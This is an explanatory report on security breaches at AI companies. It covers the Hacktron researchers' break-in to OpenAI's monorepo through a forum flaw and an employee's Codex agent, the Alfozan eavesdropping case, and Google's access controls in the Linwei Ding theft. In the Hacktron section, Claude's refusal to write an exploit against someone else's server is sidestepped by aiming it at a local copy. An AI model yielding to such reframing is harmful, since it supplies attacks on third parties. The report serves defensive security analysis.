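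Better access software could reduce the number of people who can open the monorepo, make their permission expire and record who asked for it. But to hide a training method from the billing team, OpenAI would still have to move the method's code to another repository and change all the programs that depend on its old location.

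## Hacktron: outsiders reach the repository through an employee's account

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security startup, broke into OpenAI's internal monorepo in less than 72 hours, starting from its public discussion forum. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI's bug bounty program, and they used Anthropic's Claude models to help. They reported their findings to OpenAI, and The Wall Street Journal made the break-in public on September 17.

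### From the forum to the repository

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, software that another company maintains. On July 23 the researchers began examining how the forum handled uploaded images, and they found a flaw that could give them control of its server. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't turn the flaw into a reliable attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and the new model had a working attack within hours, according to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026). Claude also refused at first to write an attack on somebody else's server, so the researchers had it attack their own copy of the forum. On July 25 they used the attack on OpenAI's forum.

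Most of what a forum server holds is already public, but this one also held login tokens for people who had signed in with their OpenAI accounts. A login token is a string of characters that shows a website that someone has already signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, as 张 recounts, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers took over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several employees, according to The Hacker News, a cybersecurity site. Those employees only had to have logged in to the forum, and didn't have to click on anything.

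One of the employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub organization. Codex could therefore work on OpenAI's code with that employee's permissions, and the researchers could give it instructions about the monorepo without touching the employee's laptop or learning a password.

They told Codex to open a pull request adding the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (for "proof of concept") and links to their social media accounts to a README, a documentation file. OpenAI did not accept the change. Trent calls the episode "a demonstrated write path into the internal monorepo", which slightly overstates what happened, because a pull request only proposes a change. The researchers showed that they could get into the repository and ask for an edit, but not that they could alter the code that OpenAI's engineers build on.

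About 14 hours after Hacktron's first submission, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side of the problem. It reduced what the forum's tokens could access and cancelled the affected ones, according to *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. Discourse fixed the image flaw the day it heard about it.

On September 1 OpenAI paid the team $6,500. The company said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", because its bounty program did not cover testing the forum. 第一财经 describes the whole exercise as authorized testing, but OpenAI's statement suggests that the first step was not authorized. The payment was small compared with the $100,000 maximum OpenAI had set the year before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

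### The dates and the order of events

Deutscher writes that the researchers built their first version of the attack on June 23 and that Anthropic released Opus 5 the next day. Hacktron's own post, as both Plumb and Trent retell it, puts the work in July. July is correct, since everyone agrees that the attack depended on Opus 5, and 李's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”*, another Chinese account, dates the model's release to July 24. Deutscher's days of the month match the others, so she probably wrote the wrong month. OpenAI's forum also lists a July 27 post announcing that the forum "is back!", which fits an interruption in late July, though the forum could have been offline for some other reason.

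The accounts agree more closely on how long the breach took. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) and Plumb both put it at no more than 72 hours.

Accounts disagree about whether Hacktron reported the problem before or after it entered the monorepo. According to Deutscher, the researchers notified OpenAI about three hours after they took over the forum, and only then used an employee's account to find out how far the problem went. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they entered the monorepo first. Plumb mentions an "initial" submission, so Hacktron may have made more than one and sent the proof from the monorepo later.

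The order matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring. If the company already had a report, its staff had some chance to watch the intruders at work, but otherwise OpenAI seems to have learned about the intrusion from the intruders themselves. Hacktron says that it tried the same kind of image attack on many companies and that only Shopify noticed, as Trent recounts. This suggests that OpenAI missed the attack on its forum, but it doesn't show whether anyone there would have noticed an outsider reading the code.

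### What the researchers read

Plumb and Trent write that the team read no source code. 李 adds that the researchers had Codex open the pull request so that they could prove their access without looking at sensitive code. All three rely on Hacktron for this. The researchers are best placed to know what they read, but they also had good reason to say they had read very little, since they were inside another company's systems and hoping for a reward.

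张, summarizing the Journal's story, writes that the researchers used ChatGPT to read files in the monorepo and stopped when they realized they might come across sensitive data. 第一财经 says only that they were *able* to read some of the files.

Only OpenAI's own review seems to rest on records. It found "limited" reading, but the two Chinese accounts translate the finding differently. 张 says the limited reading covered information about private repositories and code changes, while 第一财经 says it also covered the code itself. The review concerned GitHub, so it would not have shown what an intruder saw in the employee's old ChatGPT conversations.

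Both versions may be true. Codex had to open the README to edit it, and a README is a file in the monorepo but not source code. If the researchers opened only that and a few other documents, they read files, as the Journal reported, but no source code, as Hacktron said. They may also have glanced at some code and not mentioned it. Nobody says that they copied the monorepo or looked for a particular secret.

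### One reader's account

Hacktron got whichever employees had logged in to the forum, without selecting those who worked on anything secret. It needed only one whose Codex account could open the monorepo, and that employee might have worked on training methods or on the payments page. When everyone with access to the code can see many projects, an outsider doesn't need to target someone who works on a particular one.

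Suppose 1,000 engineers can open a company's code and 30 of them work on a secret training method. If the method is in a monorepo that all 1,000 can read, an outsider who takes over any one of their accounts can read it too. If it is in a separate repository that only the 30 can open, an outsider who takes over one account at random has a 3% chance of reaching it. The chance rises to about 9% with three accounts and about 46% with 20. Dividing the code would therefore help a great deal against someone who gets a few accounts by luck, but less against someone who can take dozens or knows whom to target.

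The same limit applied in an earlier incident at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company disclosed that malware had reached two employees' devices through TanStack, a supplier of free programming tools. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that the malware got into "a limited subset of internal source code repositories" that the two employees could open, and that it took only some credentials. The damage could extend no further than what those two employees could read. If that included the monorepo, the limit still left a lot exposed, and OpenAI was fortunate that the malware was built to collect passwords and keys rather than training methods.

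### The login flaw was a separate failure

Hacktron's researchers got in because a login token from a help forum also worked on employees' ChatGPT accounts, not because the monorepo was broad. Hacktron explicitly blamed OpenAI's login system, not Discourse. Any other service that used the same login could have given the same access. OpenAI had not publicly described the flaw when The Hacker News wrote about it on September 19, so most public information about it comes from Hacktron.

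Trent blames the login system for nearly everything. He argues that a community site and an employee's work tools should never share a login that can pass from one to the other. This correctly explains how the researchers got in, but not why a single account then gave access to so much.

The two failures need different repairs. OpenAI fixed the login flaw in about 14 hours, but the fix didn't change which employees could read the monorepo. If OpenAI had divided its code perfectly but left the login flaw alone, an intruder could still have gone through employees' messages. The researchers wrote that the scope of what they could theoretically reach "was huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails", because people connect all sorts of services to Codex and ChatGPT.

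The third failure was that the forum was still running an old version of the image software, although the software's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier.

### A coding agent with an employee's permissions

A few years ago, an outsider who took over an employee's chatbot account would have got only a history of conversations, which might have been embarrassing or even valuable. 李 lists GitHub, Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive among the services that someone can now connect to a ChatGPT or Codex account. Each connection makes the agent more useful but also gives an intruder another service to reach.

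Erik Avakian, the former state security chief, told Plumb that companies worried about agents should begin "with the credential", meaning the password, key or token that an agent uses. He said they should find out whose permissions each agent uses, which repositories it can read and what else it can reach. He recommends giving agents their own identities, short-lived credentials and access to as few repositories as possible. GitHub supports some of this by letting a company limit an app to selected repositories and by making the app's tokens expire after an hour.

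Making tokens expire quickly would probably not have stopped Hacktron. The researchers controlled the employee's account, and whoever controls the account can usually get the agent a new token by giving it another task. Quick expiry works better against someone who has stolen only the token.

A separate identity for the agent could have helped more, provided it had narrower permissions than the employee. An engineer may need to read ten repositories over a year, while her agent needs only one for today's task. A separate identity would also let the security team distinguish what the agent read from what she read herself. But narrower permissions would not help much if the one repository the agent needs is the monorepo.

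The researchers instructed OpenAI's own agent, Codex, through an account that was supposed to have access. An employee who asks Codex about unfamiliar code is using it as intended, so a thief's questions from the same account might not have stood out.

### Whether size still protects a codebase

Reuters' sources suggested that the monorepo's size and disorder once protected it, and that AI agents have removed this protection. The argument is plausible, and the Hacktron case often appears as an example. 第一财经, for instance, ends its account by saying that defenses based on complexity and a shortage of experts are under new pressure.

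The monorepo is big. Hacktron's pull request was number 1186742, and GitHub numbers pull requests and issues (reports of problems or tasks) in a single sequence, so OpenAI's people and agents had probably opened more than a million of them. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Scaling Git at OpenAI* that the monorepo's size and the demands on it had grown "at a staggering pace" over the past year. The company built a new storage system, Pando, to keep up with the amount of development that Codex makes possible, so agents are making the monorepo larger as well as easier to search.

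The repository's size was probably never much protection against a thief who could clone it, take it home and read it for as long as he liked. A foreign intelligence service could assign 50 programmers to the job, and an insider who already knew the code could tell them where to look. Size would have been a better defense against a small group or someone who expected to lose access within hours, and those are the intruders agents have helped most.

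The July intrusion is good evidence that AI has made it easier to break *in*. Opus 4.8 failed over several sessions at a task that Opus 5 finished in hours. Hacktron's whole campaign, which also included Slack, Meta and other companies, cost less than $3,000 in AI usage, according to Trent. After reading Hacktron's report, Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of the security company Abundant Security, said that until last year only a few thousand people had the skill to find flaws like these, and that agents are now making it available to people with less training, 张 reports. Pedhapati was being modest when he described his team as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex, since they find flaws for a living and began with a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to qualified security professionals. But criminals can buy access to similar accounts for as little as $800,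 according to the security company ThreatDown.

The case offers almost no evidence about how hard it is to find a secret once inside the monorepo, which is a different task from getting in. According to Hacktron, Codex only edited a README there, a file that an agent can find by its name. The researchers didn't ask it which of the past year's changes had made OpenAI's models cheaper to run. The answer would have tested the argument, but they were right not to ask.

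Better evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's security products. The company says its GPT-5.5-Cyber model can "sustain deeper analysis across large codebases". Its Codex Security agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) in 30 days and found 10,561 high-severity problems, according to The Hacker News. These products search for flaws rather than trade secrets, but both tasks require an agent to work out what unfamiliar code does and how its parts fit together.

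A thief who wants a training method must also tell the experiments that worked from the many that did not, and the results may be stored outside the repository. An agent could partly get around this by checking which methods the company's main training program uses, since engineers tend to keep what works and leave the rest in old folders.

A codebase's size therefore probably protects it very little now, though the Hacktron case can't prove this. Size still slows down anyone copying all of it, and a very large download may set off an alarm. But a thief with an agent may not need a large download. The thief can request only the few files that matter, which looks like ordinary work.

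## The Alfozan case: an engineer accused of spying on executives

US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where the company's executives met. Unlike Hacktron's researchers, who needed an employee's account to get into OpenAI, he already had access as an employee. He denies the charge and has not been tried.

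### The charge and the dispute over bail

OpenAI staff found the recorder around September 30, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded that Alfozan had planted it, told the FBI and fired him. The FBI arrested him on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with secretly listening in on other people's conversations with a device, or trying to. He could get five years in prison, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

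Alfozan is charged with eavesdropping, although officials used the language of espionage when they announced his arrest. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting as a foreign agent or stealing trade secrets, but they have said he could face "additional serious charges", according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). By comparison, in 2019 the Department of Justice charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia.

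Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). His lawyer David Rizk then asked the court to release him, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that Rizk seemed to presume, "without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Both sides could be right, since an unfinished investigation may not have found anything new yet.

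Judge Alex Tse had refused to release Alfozan in October. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, had offered almost all of Alfozan's assets, about $1 million, as a guarantee. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that Tse asked whether the Saudi government would reimburse Alfozan if he fled. On November 24, Tse changed his mind and set a $1 million bond. Alfozan is to pay half, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

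Tse cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The bail decision does not settle whether he planted the recorder. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. Their request was still pending on the morning of December 3, a few hours before a hearing on it, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20.

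### The recorder and the September recordings

According to the complaint, someone wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and connected it to a USB socket behind the room's television on about September 28. Its contents were encrypted. Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before staff found the device, and prosecutors say he went in and checked behind the television. He was not authorized to enter the room. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to place others elsewhere in the office.

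According to KQED's caption, a picture from the footage shows Alfozan planting the device on October 5, but OpenAI had found the device five days earlier. ABC News describes hidden-camera footage of him checking a device, which suggests that the picture shows him returning to the room after OpenAI had begun watching it.

Prosecutors say that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of which captured OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. But the recorder behind the television was there for only about two days at the end of that month. If the prosecutors' dates are right, most of the recordings must have come from another device or from earlier visits. The Department of Justice calls the recorder behind the television "Recording Device 1", which suggests that investigators know of a second.

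Prosecutors have tried to rule out ordinary reasons for the recordings, such as avoiding note-taking, by saying that Alfozan recorded many meetings that he "had no authority to, and did not, attend", according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one of those meetings involved representatives of a foreign government. Investigators also say they found AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. If prosecutors are right about who attended the meetings, note-taking does not explain those recordings. Calendars and camera footage should help a jury decide whether he was there.

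### The Saudi contacts

In a memo to the court, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. Alfozan said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Focal News reports that he was also in touch with the Saudi communications ministry, and CNBC found that he was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm.

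As described, these messages are about a job. They could suggest a motive, since a new employer might welcome inside information about OpenAI, but an experienced AI engineer is worth recruiting even without that information. Prosecutors have not said what they think he meant to do with the recordings.

The travel evidence can also be read two ways. FBI agents arrested Alfozan three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. His lawyers say he was going for about two months of paternity leave and had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. That timing helps him less if the recordings began in early September. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", which included finding an apartment and a job for his wife. These sound like plans for a longer stay. But he also had a US citizenship interview in November, and Pernik said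 in court that he was "weeks away from achieving every immigrant's dream".

### How AI search over company documents works

According to the court filing that Reuters cited, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' meetings and travel, including trips to Saudi Arabia. Many companies now have such tools, which answer employees' questions from company files.

A typical tool copies the text of documents, chat messages and calendar entries and cuts it into short passages. An AI model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool stores these lists in an index, with links to the original documents. When an employee asks a question, the tool converts the question into a list of numbers too, finds the passages with the closest lists, and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Other tools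 skip the index and have an AI agent run ordinary searches in each service, read the results and search again.

Because the tool searches by meaning, the employee can find a document without knowing its name, its location or the words in it. Asking "Which executives are going to the Gulf this fall?" can turn up an itinerary that lists only "Riyadh, Nov 9 to 12". The tool can also combine details that reveal little separately, such as a hotel booking, a blocked-out afternoon in a calendar and a chat message about visas.

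The information an answer can include depends on whose permissions the tool uses. To build the index, the tool usually needs an account that can read nearly everything. If it then answers every question from the whole index, a junior engineer can learn what is in the chief executive's files. A safer tool checks which documents the person asking is allowed to open and gives only those to the language model. Giving the model everything and instructing it not to reveal restricted material is much weaker, because people can often get around such instructions with the right prompts. The check also has to use current permissions. If the tool updates its copy of the permissions only at night, an employee who loses access to a folder in the morning can keep getting answers from it all day.

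Even an AI search tool that checks permissions perfectly will expose documents that people have shared too widely. Suppose an executive assistant saves the executives' itineraries in a folder that the whole company can open, because drivers, security guards and the travel desk need them. For years nobody else looks because nobody else knows the folder exists. Once the company installs the search tool, any employee can get the itineraries with one question, although no permission has changed. Coding agents similarly expose files in a messy monorepo.

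If OpenAI's tool followed Alfozan's own permissions, he could have opened the same documents by hand, and the remedy would be to share fewer of them. If the tool had broader access than he did, OpenAI would need to fix the tool. It isn't clear which of these problems, if either, OpenAI had.

### Which controls could have helped

Restrictions on code would not have stopped a microphone. Neither would restrictions on documents, because the secrets were in what people said aloud.

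A locked door might have kept Alfozan out of the room. OpenAI had fingerprint scanners on certain rooms by the summer of 2025, but whether this was one of them is not public. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter. Prosecutors say he did enter, so either nothing enforced the rule or he got around it. Disabling the television's USB port would have been an easy precaution, though a recorder with its own battery could still be hidden under the table. Regular searches of the room could find both kinds of recorder. If the September recordings came from this room, such searches either did not happen that month or missed the device for weeks.

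The cameras helped identify a suspect, but apparently nobody was alerted while the recorder was running. Comparing the footage with the meeting schedule might have alerted OpenAI sooner, because an engineer who keeps visiting an executive room without a meeting there stands out. But someone has to make that comparison, and most people filmed in a corridor are there for ordinary reasons.

No control at OpenAI could have prevented the planning. The FBI says that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot, which was separate from the internal tool, to work out how to plant the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The transcripts investigators describe were on a personal computer, which an employer normally has no right to search.

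The document searches are a better case for dividing access. If only the executives, their assistants and a few others could open the itineraries, a tool that respected permissions would not have shown him their contents. The Twitter case was similar. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had used their access to get private information about critics of the Saudi government. The Star-Advertiser's *Saudis recruited Twitter workers to spy on critics, U.S. says* quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that the misuse "would not have been possible" had Twitter restricted access properly. This is a little too strong, since somebody at Twitter had to be able to open users' records, but one of the two was a media partnership manager, whose job probably didn't require it.

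Logging could have exposed the searches, and a log of questions is more revealing than a log of opened files. A security team can learn more from a product engineer's question about where the executives will be next month than from a record that the engineer opened a file called "November logistics". But if 3,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day, the team has 60,000 questions a day to sort through, and many people ask about an executive's travel to schedule a meeting. An alarm limited to a few sensitive subjects and to people outside the executives' own staff would be more practical.

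Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's November 24 report, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). The upload is suspicious only if the files belonged to OpenAI, since people also store personal files on Dropbox. A company can block Dropbox on its own laptops, or block only uploads of company documents, and it can record each attempt. OpenAI already limited its research computers to approved internet destinations in 2024. Applying the same rule to ordinary laptops would inconvenience engineers, who use many outside websites.

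An employee can get around all of this by photographing the screen with a phone. The laptop sends nothing, and the company's records show at most that he opened the file. Some companies print the reader's name faintly across confidential documents, which makes a leaked photograph traceable but does not prevent it. Denying him permission to open the file is more reliable, but it works only if he doesn't need the file for his job.

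Vetting might have revealed the Saudi connections, some of which Alfozan may have had before OpenAI hired him. A company can also require employees to report outside positions and approaches from foreign governments. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a reason to ask about the investment firm if he held that position while working at OpenAI, but it could not have revealed his WhatsApp messages. Many honest engineers also have friends in government or get job offers from abroad.

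### Code and model weights

Alfozan was a product team engineer, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, so he probably had access to the monorepo. If the five people who spoke to Reuters are right, he could have read code for projects unrelated to his own, though no public evidence shows that he did.

After the arrest, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indications of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". This is fairly reassuring about the weights, because few employees should be able to reach them and access requires several approvals, so a product engineer accessing them should stand out. But the statement was provisional, since the FBI was still investigating.

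The word "inappropriately" makes the statement less informative about code. A product engineer breaks no access rule by opening a folder of training code in the monorepo, so OpenAI could have made the same statement even if it had found that Alfozan read such a folder. The company may have meant something stricter, such as that it checked what he had read against what his work required, but it did not say so.

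He may also have cloned the monorepo, in which case investigators would have to examine his laptop to find out which folders he opened.

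## Google: a shared repository with restricted files, and a theft by an engineer

Google has for years kept nearly all its code in a monorepo while using software it built itself to stop some engineers from reading parts of it. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole AI secrets from the company, and his job required him to work with confidential information of that kind.

Most public information about Google's monorepo comes from Potvin and Levenberg's *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016). At that time, 95% of Google's software developers used the monorepo. It held about a billion files, took up 86 terabytes and had a history of about 35 million commits. Only about nine million of the files were distinct source files, which contained two billion lines of code. The rest included configuration files, documentation and old copies. These figures are ten years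 old, and the monorepo is presumably much bigger now.

### How Google restricts a single file

Google keeps its monorepo in a system called Piper, which can attach a list of permitted readers to an individual file. An engineer who isn't on the list gets an error when she tries to open the file, but she can still use the rest of the monorepo as before. A team with a secret training method could therefore restrict access to its folder without moving it out of the monorepo.

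Google used these lists sparingly. Potvin and Levenberg wrote that all full-time engineers could see more than 99% of the files, and that Google could control important configuration files and business-critical algorithms more tightly. So a Google engineer in 2016 could read a lot of code unrelated to her work, much as Reuters' sources later said of OpenAI's engineers. But 1% of a billion files is ten million, enough to include a company's most valuable secrets, and the percentage doesn't show whether Google restricted the right files.

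Piper also logs who reads each file. If someone saves a password in the monorepo by mistake, administrators can delete the file and check the log to see whether anyone opened it before it was deleted.

The log is useful because most Google engineers did not download the monorepo. More than 80% of Piper's users worked through a system that shows all the files as if they were on the engineer's own machine, but fetches each one from Google's servers when she opens it. Maya, the imaginary billing engineer, left no record on the server when she opened a folder in her own clone, but she would have left one at Google if she had worked in the usual way.

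Someone still has to examine the log. Piper handled about 500,000 read requests a second on an average workday, most of them from automated systems that build and test programs. A security team would have to filter those out to see what people were reading.

Google also requires reviews before anyone can change the code. An engineer can propose an edit to almost any file, but a colleague has to check its quality, and an owner of the folder has to agree that it belongs there. Like GitHub's merge rules, these reviews don't limit who can read the code. If anything, they encourage a company to leave its code open. Google can safely let thousands of engineers suggest fixes to each other's work because the owners can refuse, and the engineers need to see the code to suggest those fixes.

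### Dividing readers on GitHub

GitHub has no such lists for single files, so a company that wants to hide a folder from some of its engineers has to move it to another repository, as OpenAI says it has done with much of its most sensitive work. Potvin and Levenberg thought Google would have to split its monorepo into thousands of repositories if it switched to Git, mainly to keep Git fast enough to use. Google's Android code was already in Git, in more than 800 repositories.

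After the company moves the folder to another repository, anyone with read access to the old one can still recover the folder from its history. To prevent this, the company has to rewrite the history to remove the folder and then ask every engineer to delete their old clone and make a new one, and it can't be sure that all of them will.

The company also has to check who can open the new repository, because GitHub by default lets every member of an organization read all of its repositories. Unless the company changes that setting, every member can still read all the code after it is split.

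Splitting code into separate repositories does make access easier to check than Google's method does. An administrator can review the members of 50 repositories in an afternoon, but a wrong access list on one file among a billion could go unnoticed for years.

### What Linwei Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers, including programs that help GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI models, work efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued from time to time until May 2, 2023.

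Prosecutors' count of the files grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), which first charged him, put the number at more than 500, and the 2025 version put it at more than 1,000. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

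The alleged secrets fell into seven categories, none of which included model weights. Three concerned TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, and covered the chips' internal specifications, the machines that hold them and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's GPU machines and their software, and two covered a custom network card, the SmartNIC, and its software. Together the documents explained how Google links thousands of chips into a supercomputer that can train a large model.

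Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes app on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. In the indictment, the phrase "Google source files" refers to the original files he copied from, not to source code specifically. Most of the categories consist of design documents and specifications. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reported that he took text and screenshots from Moma, Google's intranet. There is thus no sign that the documents came from the monorepo, and Piper's lists and logs may have had no bearing on the theft.

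The engineer was looking for work in China when the uploads began. That month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and in June 2022 Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. According to one of its documents for colleagues, "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

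### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on December 2, 2023, when he was in China and uploaded more files to a second personal account. Some of the 66 files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues, The Wire China reports. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the confidential material he had, and Fuller closed the case.

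The first account still held more than 1,000 files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

In late December someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. Google cut off his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

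Google's security staff said at the trial that they had missed the first uploads because their monitoring tool recognized Google's documents partly by details such as the author's name and the folder a file came from. Copying and pasting removed those details. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports testimony to the same effect.

The amount of data was also a problem, as Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If the volume was similar while Ding was copying, and each document counted as one upload, about one in 1.7 million of the recorded transfers was his.

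The indictment describes an alert at Google for employees whose badge and computer appear to be in different places. In early December, Ding's badge opened a door at his California office on three days when he was in China, because a colleague was scanning it for him. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told the magazine that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That seems fair for missing the mismatch and for closing the December inquiry without looking at Ding's earlier uploads, but a bit harsh for missing the copying, which he had made hard to recognize.

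### The verdict and the sentence

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government.

In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or give him a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on August 20 he threw out Ding's convictions on all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

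Chhabria objected partly to the timing. The uploads ended in spring 2023, but the evidence of Ding's plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn and winter. Prosecutors argued that Ding could have had the plan from the start. Chhabria found that the later evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. Accounts from early 2026 that call Ding a convicted spy, including the Justice Department's press release, are therefore out of date.

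On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years. The sentence may have been so far below the maximum partly because prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone. He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

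### Whether Ding was entitled to open the files

Prosecutors and defense lawyers disagreed about how widely Google had shared the documents. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that only employees whose jobs involved the subject could open the trade secrets, and that Ding had permission because of his work on the data centers. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice and that Google's labels made little sense, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

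The defense raised this because US law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Letting everyone read a document may therefore make it harder to prosecute someone for stealing it. The jury convicted Ding on every theft count, so it must have found that Google protected at least some documents in each category well enough, but the verdict doesn't show how many people could open them.

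Both sides' accounts imply that Ding was entitled to open at least most of the documents. Prosecutors said his job gave him access, while his lawyers said nearly everyone at Google could open many of them. His crime was to take copies out of the company for his own benefit. Compartmentalization would not have prevented that, because he worked on Google's data centers and needed access to their designs.

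Limiting access by subject might have reduced the loss. An engineer who writes software for GPUs has little obvious need for the internal specifications of a TPU or the design of a network card. If Google had limited Ding to GPU documents, he could have taken material in only two of the seven categories. The Wire China says that he also worked on TPUs, in which case a strict division by subject would have left him with access to five. Even within a category, he might not have needed every document.

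Google's logs show that two days after he resigned, he tried to open several files on Moma and was denied access to some of them. Those files may always have been closed to him, which would suggest that Google's restrictions had already limited what he could take. But Google may also have started to reduce his access because he was leaving.

Narrower access would have been more effective against people other than Ding. If the defense's figure is right, any of 160,000 employees and contractors could have copied many of the same designs, and so could an outsider who took over one of their accounts. Limiting the documents to a few hundred engineers would have excluded nearly all of them, though Ding would probably still have had access.

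### Monitoring what leaves the company

Closer monitoring of Ding's copying would have been more likely to stop him. Google's tool checked files for signs that they belonged to the company, and Ding removed some of those signs. It was harder to disguise that he was sending the files from a company laptop to a personal account. The Wire China reports that he converted and uploaded 129 of them on the first day. An alert for anyone who sends more than, say, 50 files a day to a personal account would have caught him that day, whatever the files contained.

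Such a rule is hard to apply at Google, where employees use Google's own storage for work, because the software has to distinguish personal accounts from company ones on the same service. Some large uploads will also be harmless, such as family photographs. A thief could stay below the limit by uploading slowly. At ten files a day, Ding would have needed about four months to upload everything, much less time than he took.

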